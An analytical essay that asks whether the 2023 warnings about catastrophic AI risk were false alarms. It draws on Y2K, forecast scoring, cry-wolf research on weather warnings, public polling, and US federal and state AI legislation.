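The sceptic, who dismissed 2026, and the alarmist, who insisted on 2025, score equally badly. Someone who said 50 percent both times would have scored 0.25, better than either of them. A newspaper could still have shortened the rewritten warning to "AI could seize power plants within two years", but in June 2025 Clifford could have pointed to the 70 percent chance it gave of nothing happening by then.

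## Y2K and the reply that prevention hides the danger

Scoring a forecast by what happened can be unfair if people acted on the forecast. Suppose an engineer puts a 90 percent chance on a dam failing by spring, the town repairs the dam, and it holds. The engineer's Brier score is 0.81, a very poor score, though the warning may have saved the town. Defenders of any warning can therefore answer the crying-wolf charge by saying that the disaster didn't happen because people listened.

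Few people seem to have defended the 2023 AI warnings by saying that prevention averted the danger. The forum essayist who searched for failed predictions came close. Critics often call AI the next Y2K, meaning the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, and the essayist replied that the day was quiet because of "a huge amount of behind-the-scenes work". But the essayist was defending the programmers and did not claim that anyone had averted an AI disaster. Advocates more often say, as Olle Häggström did, that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Crediting prevention would also require them to concede that today's safeguards work, which many of them doubt.

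### Two prevention paradoxes

People call this reply the prevention paradox, but the term first referred to the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's 1981 observation that a measure can help a population greatly while offering little to each person in it. If a seat-belt law cut everyone's yearly risk of dying in a crash from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, it would save 5,000 lives a year in a country of 50 million, but each person's yearly risk would fall by only 1 in 10,000.

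Most cases of a disease can occur among people at low risk, because there are so many of them. If 1,000 people each have a 10 percent chance of falling ill and 99,000 have a 1 percent chance, the first group produces 100 cases and the second 990. Doctors who treat only the high-risk group would miss about nine cases in ten. This is the reasoning behind measures such as a minimum price for alcohol, which John calls population strategies in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*.

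The second sense of "prevention paradox" spread during the Covid-19 pandemic, largely through Christian Drosten, the virologist who advised the German government. In April 2020 he said that "what I call the 'prevention paradox'" had set in. Early testing had helped to stop the epidemic's growth, intensive care wards were half empty, and Germans were complaining that the government had overreacted. The idea is older than his use of the phrase, and some writers call it the "preparedness paradox" to avoid confusion with Rose's paradox, which has nothing to do with false alarms.

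Drosten also said his critics looked only at Germany and ignored New York and Spain. Business Insider's *Germany's coronavirus lead said the country's restrictions worked so well* (2020) gives the death tolls at the time as 5,976 in Germany and 54,877 in the United States. The United States has about four times as many people, so its death rate was a little over twice Germany's. The two countries differed in many other ways, but the comparison was at least evidence of what might happen to a country that acted differently.

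### The fault and the repair

Y2K is the usual example of the second sense. Many programs stored years as two digits, so 1960 was "60". In 1999, such a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1960 as 99 − 60 = 39, but in 2000 it would get 0 − 60 = −60. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a case from 1992, when a 104-year-old American woman, born in "88", was invited to join a class of four-year-olds. Leaving out the century had been sensible in the 1960s, when storage was expensive and few programmers imagined that their programs would still be running in 2000.

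Engineers had two main ways to repair old software. They could expand every date to four-digit years, which was cleaner but meant simultaneously changing every system that exchanged data. Or they could have the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999, which was cheaper but postponed the problem only until 2020.

Preparing for Y2K took an enormous amount of work. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending at about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion. The consultancy Deloitte hired an aircraft hangar to hold its staff for General Motors in Europe alone. Martyn Thomas ran Deloitte's international Y2K services for several years, so he is a well-informed but not a neutral witness.

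His best evidence comes from tests that organisations ran before 2000. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. When Chrysler did the same at a car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

Some faults occurred anyway. A pumping station stopped sending oil to Istanbul, and a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. The worst British case was in a system that nine hospitals used to screen pregnant women for Down's syndrome. It miscalculated the women's ages, and more than 150 got the wrong results. Staff discovered the error only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed how many babies were being born with the condition. A faulty repair also stopped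 the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

Still, the Senate committee knew of hundreds of problems and no serious disruption. It concluded that the money had been necessary.

### Countries and firms that did little

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 1999 that the danger was exaggerated. He made the case again in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), where his main evidence was that hardly any of the unprepared had serious trouble. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British taskforce told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year. Eastern Europe mostly ignored the problem, as did many small businesses and schools.

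Quiggin concluded that most organisations should have used "fix on failure", repairing faults as they appeared, and reserved expensive checks for systems that could not be allowed to stop. He accepted that the repairs had prevented some problems, but thought most of the money had been wasted.

Defenders of the effort have several answers, which vary in quality.

The best explanation for why the unprepared had little trouble is that they benefited from other people's work. Suppliers sent corrected software to customers around the world, as The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out, so a firm could be protected without a Y2K programme of its own. Repairs also became much cheaper. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with United Nations backing, reported that fixing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996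 but only a few cents later, once good automatic tools existed. Those who started early had also found out which equipment was safe to ignore.

Quiggin replied that this doesn't fit the claim that engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asked why Australia had not waited, as Italy did. Waiting might have been cheaper for one country, but if every country had waited, there would have been no tools or corrected software to borrow.

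Another answer is that the laggards did more than people think. The center compared countries' 1999 spending per telephone line, using the number of lines as a crude measure of how many computer systems each country had. The United States spent about $195 and Italy $97, so Italy is a poor example of a country that did nothing. Bulgaria, which spent $2, is a better one. The center argued that countries which depended less on computers had less to fix, but Quiggin thought less advanced countries should have fared worse because they relied more on old machines and code.

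Some defenders say the failures happened but went unreported. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes the Senate committee's chairman as saying that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems. The committee noted that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found some in many of them. Countries might have hidden small failures such as billing errors out of embarrassment, but they couldn't have hidden a national blackout.

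In *Y2K aftermath*, Guenier compares Y2K spending to fire insurance and calls the companies that skipped the work "plain lucky". Luck is a plausible explanation for one company, but much less so for several countries and millions of small firms.

### What the reply has to show

Anyone who credits prevention for a quiet outcome has to establish three things:

1. The hazard was real, so that harm was likely if nobody acted.
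2. People took action against it.
3. The action was large enough, and reached enough of the places at risk, to explain why so little happened.

A quiet outcome can't show whether prevention worked or there was nothing to prevent, because it would look the same either way. The best test is to look at places that did not act. Rose (1985) explained why in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, using an example from epidemiology. Everyone in Scotland drinks soft water, so researchers couldn't find out whether it is harmful by studying Scots alone. They had to include regions with different water.

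Suppose, with invented numbers, that you think Y2K was equally likely to be harmless or to have a 30 percent chance of blacking out each unprepared country. Five unprepared countries then have no blackouts. If the danger was real and each country's outcome was independent, the chance of this was 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. If Y2K was harmless, the chance was 100 percent. Your belief in the danger should fall from 50 percent to 0.168 / (0.168 + 1), or about 14 percent. But if suppliers had already corrected the software in all five countries, they were not really unprepared, and the absence of blackouts is almost no evidence either way. The argument between Quiggin and his critics is largely about whether Italy and Bulgaria were really unprepared or had already been protected by their suppliers.

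The reply that prevention hid the danger is stronger for some parts of the Y2K warning than for others. It holds up well for large, date-dependent systems such as payrolls, bank records and hospital software. Tests had revealed the faults, engineers fixed them, and the systems they missed sometimes caused harm.

The reply does not hold for the more frightening prediction, that chips embedded in lifts, power stations and aircraft would fail together. Forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail. According to the Senate committee, testing in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001 percent, so the forecast was 2,000 to 3,000 times too high. Repairs are unlikely to explain much of that gap, since engineers usually had to replace the equipment to fix a faulty chip. Thomas himself accepts that people exaggerated the threat, partly to sell services and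 partly to draw attention to the real problem.

Quiggin also argued that the evidence was clear before the new year. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 percent of failures to come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. That was good evidence against a collapse, but it didn't rule out smaller disasters. If three critical failures were expected in 1999, there was still a 5 percent chance of seeing none, and five or six would have been expected in 2000. Many large organisations had also finished their repairs by then, so the lack of reported critical failures in 1999 is weak evidence about whether those repairs were worth making.

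Nobody settled whether the spending on Y2K was justified. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and its official report on the effort ran to 17 pages and included no cost-benefit analysis. In *Y2K*, a post written 25 years after the date change, Quiggin thought it "safe to say this issue will never be resolved". Programmers replied in the comments that they had fixed serious faults, including some in pathology laboratories. Quiggin had sat on the board of an organisation with no date-critical systems, and he remembered advice to check the microwave ovens.

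### The 2023 warnings, one at a time

AI has no comparison country like Bulgaria in the Y2K case, because the leading models are available in most of the world at once. The nearest substitutes are tests with a model's safeguards switched off and the record of what has happened with downloadable models.

If the pause letter is read as a forecast that the next models would be disastrous, it can't be defended by saying that prevention averted the disaster. The letter proposed a pause, and no company paused. Developers did test their models more thoroughly after 2023, but nobody has shown that this testing turned a catastrophic model into a harmless one.

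No government adopted the lowest proposed compute threshold, The Future Society's limit of 10^23 FLOP, and people downloaded and used many models above it without a catastrophe. This is similar to Quiggin's evidence from unprepared countries, and it counts against the threshold.

Prevention isn't needed to explain why the extinction warnings in Yudkowsky's article, the one-sentence statement and Hinton's estimate haven't come true, because none of them predicted a disaster so soon. It isn't needed to defend Jaan Tallinn's odds for the next big step either, because he thought that step would most likely pass without disaster.

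The reply that prevention hides the danger fails on the first requirement for Clifford's warning about cyberattacks, because the models of June 2025 lacked the skill he described, and safeguards can't be the reason they lacked it.

The reply is more plausible for the spring and summer of 2026, after Clifford's date. By then models had much more of the skill, Anthropic and software makers had taken precautions, and attacks did not rise markedly until September. This meets the first two requirements, but the third is uncertain because criminals may have needed a few months to adopt the new tools. The National Cyber Security Centre judged that following standard advice would have prevented nearly all of the autumn's incidents, which suggests that ordinary precautions work, but it did not publish a comparison of organisations that did and didn't take them.

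The reply that prevention hid the danger is most likely to hold for Amodei's warning about biological weapons, because he explicitly made safeguards a condition and his company later added them in response to the danger he had described. But the laboratory trial with safeguards off is evidence against the reply for the models of mid-2025, and nobody has repeated that trial with the models of mid-2026.

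So the reply rescues none of the 2023 warnings on present evidence. It may yet explain part of 2026.

### Excusing every warning and rewarding neglect

In an old joke, a man on a train throws powder out of the window to keep elephants away. When another passenger points out that there are no elephants for miles, he says this proves the powder works. Anyone whose warning did not come true can argue the same way, as long as someone took some action against the danger.

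Quiggin thought Y2K officials knew in advance that they would have the excuse that prevention had worked. A manager who recommended waiting would be blamed for any failure, and American courts might punish the company as well. Recommending a full check was safe, because if nothing happened, the manager could credit the checks. Executives and regulators who deal with AI have similar incentives. One protection is to ask advocates of precautions to say beforehand what they would expect to see if the precautions were unnecessary. If they can't name anything, they shouldn't get credit when nothing goes wrong.

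The opposite mistake is to treat a quiet period as proof that neglect was wise. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), a short online essay, describes two hypothetical civilisations that face asteroids. One spends heavily on detecting and deflecting them. The other does nothing and concludes after each year without an impact that its policy is working, but if an asteroid does hit, nobody is left to admit the mistake.

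If 100 careless civilisations each face a 1 percent chance of a fatal impact every year, about 61 will remain after 50 years, since 0.99^50 is 0.605. Those 61 will have perfect records but still face the same risk the following year. A perfect record therefore doesn't prove that the next year is safe, and critics make this mistake when they treat the harmless release of GPT-5 as proof that the next model is safe, though the release is some evidence about models like GPT-5.

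The essay concludes that people should be very sceptical of neglecting existential risks. That is reasonable for a danger like asteroids, which astronomers can observe. But the argument works equally well for an imaginary danger, because civilisations that ignored one would also have a perfect record of survival. It shows only that survival is weak evidence of safety, so people who warn of a danger need other evidence that it exists. The argument also applies mainly to extinction, because survivors can learn from a smaller disaster. If Y2K had blacked out Italy, Italians would have known that they should have prepared.

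The careful civilisation also keeps a record of the asteroids it deflected, so its astronomers can show doubters that some were on course to hit. The Swedish utility had the same kind of evidence after its reactor shut down in a test. It is therefore possible to prevent a disaster and still show that the danger was real. AI developers can keep a similar record by having outsiders test each new model with its safeguards off and publishing what it could do.

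## How much credibility the advocates should have lost, and how much they did

Since prevention doesn't excuse the 2023 warnings that didn't come true, the people who gave them should have lost some credibility. How much depends on how likely they said the danger was. The arithmetic is more favorable to them on the separate question of whether they were right to speak up at all.

### When a false alarm is worth raising

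Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, argues that a good lookout raises many false alarms. A precaution, such as the pause the letter called for, is worth taking when the probability of the danger is greater than the loss the precaution causes divided by the loss it would prevent.

If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as making a trip up the hill, the villagers should go whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1 percent. They could answer 99 false alarms for every real one and break even. This assumes that a trip always saves the sheep. If it works only half the time, they break even at 49 false alarms for every real one.

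Grace thinks the fear of being caught crying wolf is itself harmful. Several people had asked her whether AI safety advocates raised the alarm about some earlier GPT model, and she knew of nobody who had. But she thinks rushing to deny it implies that even one false alarm would be shameful. People who see a real but unlikely danger may then keep quiet until they are certain, by which time it could be too late.

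A reader objected that the neighbours have to climb the hill too. Suppose the flock is worth 100 trips to the shepherd but only 10 to the neighbours, and one shout in 20 is real. The shepherd gains by shouting every time. But the neighbours make 20 trips to save something worth 10 to them, so they eventually stop coming, even if there is a wolf.

The objection is good, and it applies to AI. For an advocate who thinks everyone's life is at stake, the possible loss is very large relative to the burden of precautions. That ratio is much lower for a company that would have to stop training its next model, or for a patient hoping for a drug that AI might help to find. All three can agree on the odds and still disagree about what to do.

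Engineers who design earthquake warnings have the same difficulty. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* recommends different alert thresholds for users with different tolerance for false alarms. People who lose little by stopping work should get alerts at lower odds than people who lose a lot. Unlike a shout of "wolf", a statement that there is a 5 percent chance of a wolf lets the shepherd go out while the neighbours wait for 10 percent, without misleading any of them.

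Warnings can also be wrong more often and still be worth acting on when the response they call for is modest. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* makes this point about disease outbreaks. Officials can review a laboratory's readiness on weak evidence, because the review costs little and is useful anyway, but they need more confidence before reorganising a health service. Likewise, reporting rules for AI developers are worth having at a much lower probability of danger than a ban on training would require.

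### What a miss says about the person who warned

An alarm can be worth raising and still count against the person who raised it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the penalty. Suppose you think a stranger is equally likely to be accurate, so that events given a 20 percent chance happen 20 percent of the time, or an alarmist, whose predicted disasters have only a 2 percent chance whatever the stated odds. The stranger gives a disaster a 20 percent chance, and it doesn't happen. The chance of that was 80 percent if the stranger is accurate and 98 percent if not, so the probability that the stranger is accurate is now

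0.8 / (0.8 + 0.98) ≈ 45 percent.

The even starting odds cancel out. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

| What you have seen | Chance that the stranger is accurate |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One warning at 20%, no disaster | 45% |
| One warning at 90%, no disaster | 9% |
| Five independent warnings at 20%, no disasters | 27% |
| The same five, then a sixth warning at 20% that comes true | 78% |

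The stranger should lose very little credibility if an event he gave a 20 percent chance doesn't happen, but almost all of it if he gave the event a 90 percent chance. The losses from repeated misses at 20 percent add up, but one correct forecast more than makes up for five misses, because an alarmist would rarely have gotten it right.

The five misses count as five only if they are independent. If five people repeat one warning because they read the same paper, its failure counts as one miss, and the figure is 45 percent instead of 27. Matt Clifford and Dario Amodei gave their warnings about biological weapons seven weeks apart, and both extrapolated from the same few years of progress, so a critic who counts two failures is partly counting one failure twice. Advocates make the reverse mistake when they present a long list of signatories as though each had investigated the danger alone.

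Jaan Tallinn put the risk from the next generation of models at 7 percent. By this method, one harmless generation would lower his credibility only from 50 percent to 49, and ten such generations would lower it to 37 percent.

Clifford's credibility is harder to score because he gave no odds. A listener who took his "could" to mean 20 percent should have lowered his credibility to 45 percent in June 2025, when AI models fell short of what he had described. A listener who knew only the headlines, and took them to mean 90 percent, should have lowered it to 9 percent. The headline writers caused most of his loss of credibility in the second case.

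The two hypotheses are crude, because a person can be well calibrated about cyberattacks but not about biology. The calculation also assumes that people adjust their beliefs by the right amount, and the evidence on whether they do comes mostly from weather-related studies.

### Tornadoes, hurricanes and a dam siren

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touched down in the warned area during the warning. Forecasters have worried for decades about what researchers call the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop taking shelter after repeated false alarms.

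The most worrying evidence for the cry-wolf effect comes from casualty records. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings that are false). With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between places, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. But the data didn't show whether the people killed or injured had heard a warning and ignored it.

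Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, measured behaviour more directly by interviewing people within a month of a severe storm about what they had done when the warning came. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take any protective action. Based on the published coefficient, the odds fell by about 18 percent for a ten-percentage-point increase in the false alarm ratio.

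Yet the same people had little idea how many false alarms they had experienced. Nearly 65 percent rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false, and their ratings did not predict their behaviour. It is strange that the false alarm ratio would change how people behave but not how high they think it is. Perhaps people respond to experience without keeping count, or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about their result.

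*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a later and larger study, surveyed 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states and found that the actual false alarm ratio in their counties did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of what the fable would suggest. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 44 percent said they would be more critical of future warnings, but 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. Respondents also expected to feel more relief and gratitude, but no more anger.

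A weakness in that study favours its reassuring result. The false alarm ratio in respondents' counties averaged about 87 percent, and for nearly a third of them it was 100 percent. With so many counties near the top of the range, the surveys had little chance of detecting whether people respond differently to reliable and unreliable warning systems. They also relied on what people said they had done or would do.

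Hurricanes offer a cleaner natural experiment. In 1996 Hurricanes Bertha and Fran both seemed to be heading for South Carolina, and people evacuated the coast each time, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Susan Cutter studied how residents responded to the two evacuation orders. Trainor and colleagues list it among the studies that found no cry-wolf effect, and they cite similar findings for floods.

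Experiments, however, have found that false alarms can weaken people's response to later warnings. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes experiments in which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled them. Each cancellation made the next threat less credible. In a more recent online experiment, participants spent points on protection over ten simulated seasons. Those who received forecasts with many false alarms spent less than those who received accurate forecasts. But participants whose forecasts often missed real disasters spent more, even when no disaster was forecast, because they no longer trusted forecasts of safety.

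People who give false reassurance can also lose trust. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker intention to respond to later warnings. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* notes that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière justified, even though the Caribbean volcano did not erupt as feared, while failures to warn of eruptions elsewhere drew years of criticism.

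Tornado warnings may be too favorable a comparison for AI warnings, though. Roughly one in four comes true, so people in tornado country see regular proof that the danger is real. The residents of Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a dam in Washington State, have had no such proof. The dam's siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. The first time, in July 2020, terrified residents jammed the roads. After later alarms, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found nobody else there. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew waiting was probably wrong.

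Extinction warnings, like the Carnation siren, have no past successes. But the siren's failures were malfunctions, with no forecast behind them. People care about this distinction. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, most respondents understood the idea, and more than three-quarters of those volunteered a view on whether the warning had been justified. An advocate who gave good reasons for a 10 percent risk can reasonably hope that people will be more patient with them than with a broken siren.

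Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, who found that people were more likely to trust and follow a winter weather warning if it included a probability. Lim and colleagues found that reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference to compliance. If these findings carry over to AI, advocates have more to gain from stating probabilities than from keeping quiet until they are sure.

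### The backlash that advocates expected

Some advocates predicted a loss of credibility before any deadline had passed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of advanced AI at Cambridge, wrote in 2023 that the year's campaign might have succeeded too early. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, but the public was hearing that it was close. He imagined 2028 with many benefits from AI, some ordinary harms and no catastrophe. In that scenario, the alarm of 2023 would look silly just as the most dangerous period was beginning and advocates most needed politicians to listen.

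He advised advocates to say openly that nobody knew the date and that it could well be decades off, while explaining why the work had to start early. He also told them not to gloat about winning the public debate, which they might lose again within five years. And he urged them to stay on good terms with researchers who study present harms such as bias, since those researchers were likely to look right first.

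Others disagreed with Ó hÉigeartaigh at the time. They expected AI to be so impressive by the early 2030s that nobody would laugh at people who had worried about it in 2023. One reply was that impressive products would make AI seem harmless, because people would enjoy the benefits without experiencing the danger. Later events partly support both sides. The reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 resembled his scenario on a small scale, though it came three years early and was brought on by disappointment with a product. It was also brief, because AI improved so quickly in 2026.

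Helen Toner raised a narrower concern in late 2025, in one of the interviews that Obsolete introduced. She worried that very short timelines were setting up a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment". Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, she was describing a future loss of credibility and did not say that people had already stopped believing the advocates.

### Critics who say people believed too much

Critics who say that real damage was done mostly mean something other than lost credibility. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (January 2025), Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst who studies industrial economics, argues that the advocates brought about what they feared. By insisting that superintelligence was possible and enormously powerful, he writes, they persuaded ambitious people to build it. He points out that Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's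 institute, and that Tallinn was another early investor. OpenAI's founders took inspiration from Yudkowsky's arguments, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the AI safety movement, gave OpenAI $30 million.

He expected the same of governments. An American government convinced that AI was the key to the future would fund it for military purposes, as it had other powerful technologies, rather than halt it through regulation.

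Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter Tomorrow's Mess, thought this had happened by March 2026. Amodei had refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human control, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had reacted furiously. *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (BB, 2026) reprints much of Mock's essay, which compares Hegseth to a six-year-old who has watched McDonald's adverts all day and is then driven past one of its restaurants. Advocates had told officials for years that whoever controlled AI would control the future, so, Mock argues, an impulsive official wanted control of it.

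Mock also calls the doomers' forecasts wrong "nearly without exception", on the grounds that the future they imagine keeps failing to arrive. Mock names no forecast in the passage, and treats a date still in the future as if it had passed. But Mock's main complaint is that policymakers and the media accepted the advocates' premise, and so gave up the argument for treating AI as a normal technology under normal rules.

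Gary Marcus agreed with Mock the same week. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he writes that advocates who declared AGI imminent gave the AI companies free publicity, helped persuade the White House that chatbots were vital to the nation, and drew attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography. He mentions a boy-who-cried-wolf problem only near the end, as something that may happen when real AGI arrives.

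Kevin Roose said that people had begun to discount the warnings, while the critics Mock, Marcus and Landau-Taylor say that powerful people took them far too seriously. These claims conflict if taken at face value, but both could be true if officials believed that AI would be powerful and ignored the warnings that it would be dangerous. That would be a failure of persuasion rather than a loss of credibility from false alarms, because officials who had stopped believing the advocates would not have started competing with other countries to own the technology.

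It is also doubtful how much the advocates did to interest governments in AI. Landau-Taylor's evidence about the founding of the companies is good, because it consists of named people, meetings and payments. The evidence for the claim about governments is much weaker. The Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, in 2017, long before the warnings of 2023, and generals can see for themselves that software which writes code and reads intelligence reports is useful. Landau-Taylor expected the Pentagon to take charge of the research, but by 2026 it had not done so and was fighting with a company over the terms on which it could use a commercial product.

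By the standard Marcus applies to the doomers, he should lose some credibility too. His essay includes a passage from summer 2025 in which he says that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test", partly because he saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists except in menial work. Within about a year, AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics. AGI may still be a long way off, but people who listened to him in 2025 were badly prepared for 2026.

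### The public stayed worried

If the advocates had lost credibility with the public because of false alarms, concern about AI should have fallen after 2023. The Pew Research Center has used the same question since 2021 to ask American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

| Date of survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
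| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |

Concern about AI jumped in the first eight months of 2023 and has since declined only slightly, within the surveys' margin of error. The jump came while ChatGPT was spreading and the warnings were in the news, so the figures can't separate the two effects. An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

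Many people worried about AI were thinking of jobs, faked videos or their children's homework, not necessarily extinction. When the polling company YouGov asked about extinction directly, about 46 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned in April 2023 that AI could end the human race, and about 43 percent were in mid-2025. If the public had learned to ignore the warnings, you would expect a drop of more than three points over two years of harmless releases.

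However, none of these polls measured whether people trust those who gave the warnings. A person could have stopped trusting Yudkowsky and Hinton in 2024 and still become more worried after losing work to a chatbot. The literal claim that the audience has stopped listening is therefore untested. The polls show only that, if the public did lose faith in the advocates, it kept many of the same worries.

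Signatures are another rough measure of credibility. In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 came out, the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, several times as many as had signed the pause letter by May 2023. They included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden. An organisation that had lost its credibility would have struggled to attract both of them, though signing a web page is easy and the institute had become better at campaigning.

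### Experts were divided before any deadline passed

Technical experts should be the least forgiving of a failed forecast, because they remember what it said and can judge how far short the models fell. But there is less evidence about them than about any other audience.

In late 2023 Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, the same as in the group's smaller survey the year before. So the most intense year of public warnings had no visible effect on the median researcher's estimate.

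In a 2024 Pew survey of more than 1,000 AI experts, 47 percent were more excited than concerned about AI. Only 15 percent were more concerned than excited, compared with 51 percent of American adults. Ó hÉigeartaigh had cautioned advocates in 2023 that most AI researchers probably still did not see a serious, imminent danger, despite the famous names on the statements.

Both surveys came before the summer of 2025, so they can't show how Clifford's missed date or the reception of GPT-5 affected expert opinion. They do show that the advocates never had the support of most experts. The evidence since then is about individuals. The people Obsolete interviewed were undeterred, but most of them were already worried. The proposals for common limits that senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic made in late 2026 are more telling, because the limits would restrict their own employers. But those scientists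 were responding to what their own newest models could do, so their proposals are weak evidence of how they regard the forecasts of 2023.

### Washington turned before the warnings came due

The advocates plainly lost ground in the federal government. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In June the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, and in July the White House published an AI plan subtitled "Winning the Race".

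All of this happened before David Sacks declared that the doomers had been wrong, and most of it before Clifford's two years ran out on 5 June 2025. The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal the order, when the best models available were roughly as capable as GPT-4. A forecast that failed a year later can't explain that promise. Sacks's post in August gave a reason for a policy the administration had already adopted.

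Each of the other explanations fits the dates better. The new administration opposed most of what the old one had done, and Trump cancelled 77 of Biden's other actions on the day he cancelled the AI order. Officials were also thinking about competition with China. DeepSeek released R1 on inauguration day, and within a week it was the main topic of AI policy in Washington.

Industry money came later, and probably did more to prevent new federal rules than to remove the old ones. In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, backed a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The blogger Molly White quotes Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, explaining the Senate's inaction. Slotkin said that people don't understand AI, and that the arrival of "really big political money" had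 left many senators scared to stick their necks out. She did not mention failed predictions. White points out that the cryptocurrency industry's political funds had spent $10 million supporting Slotkin in 2024, so she was speaking from experience.

The dates don't rule out a weaker version of the charge. By December 2024, when Roose made his remark, several strong models had come out without harm, and an official already inclined to dismiss the advocates would have found it easier to do so than in the spring of 2023. That may have helped make the repeal painless. But it is unlikely to have decided the matter, because the same party would very likely have repealed the order even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

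### Three states went the other way

State legislators heard the same warnings, saw the same releases and, after an early defeat, passed stricter laws. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models guard against mass casualties and other extreme damage. Mock cites the bill as an example of putting theoretical future harms ahead of present ones. Newsom's stated objection was to the bill's scope, not to the warnings behind it. He thought that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security.

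A year later, seven weeks after Sacks's post, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The law describes catastrophic risk in roughly the words the advocates had used in 2023. It defines it as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, including by helping someone make a biological weapon.

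New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed had a similar requirement.

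These laws are better evidence of the advocates' standing than general polls are, because they address catastrophic harm from frontier models, and concern about that harm is the only explanation for most of their clauses. They don't prove that legislators believed the forecasts, since all three are much milder than a pause and a politician who puts the risk at 1 percent can still vote for a reporting rule. New York's original bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, which the final law cut to $1 million. The advocates got the light precautions but not the demanding ones, which fits the arithmetic of false alarms for an audience that thinks a danger is possible but unlikely.

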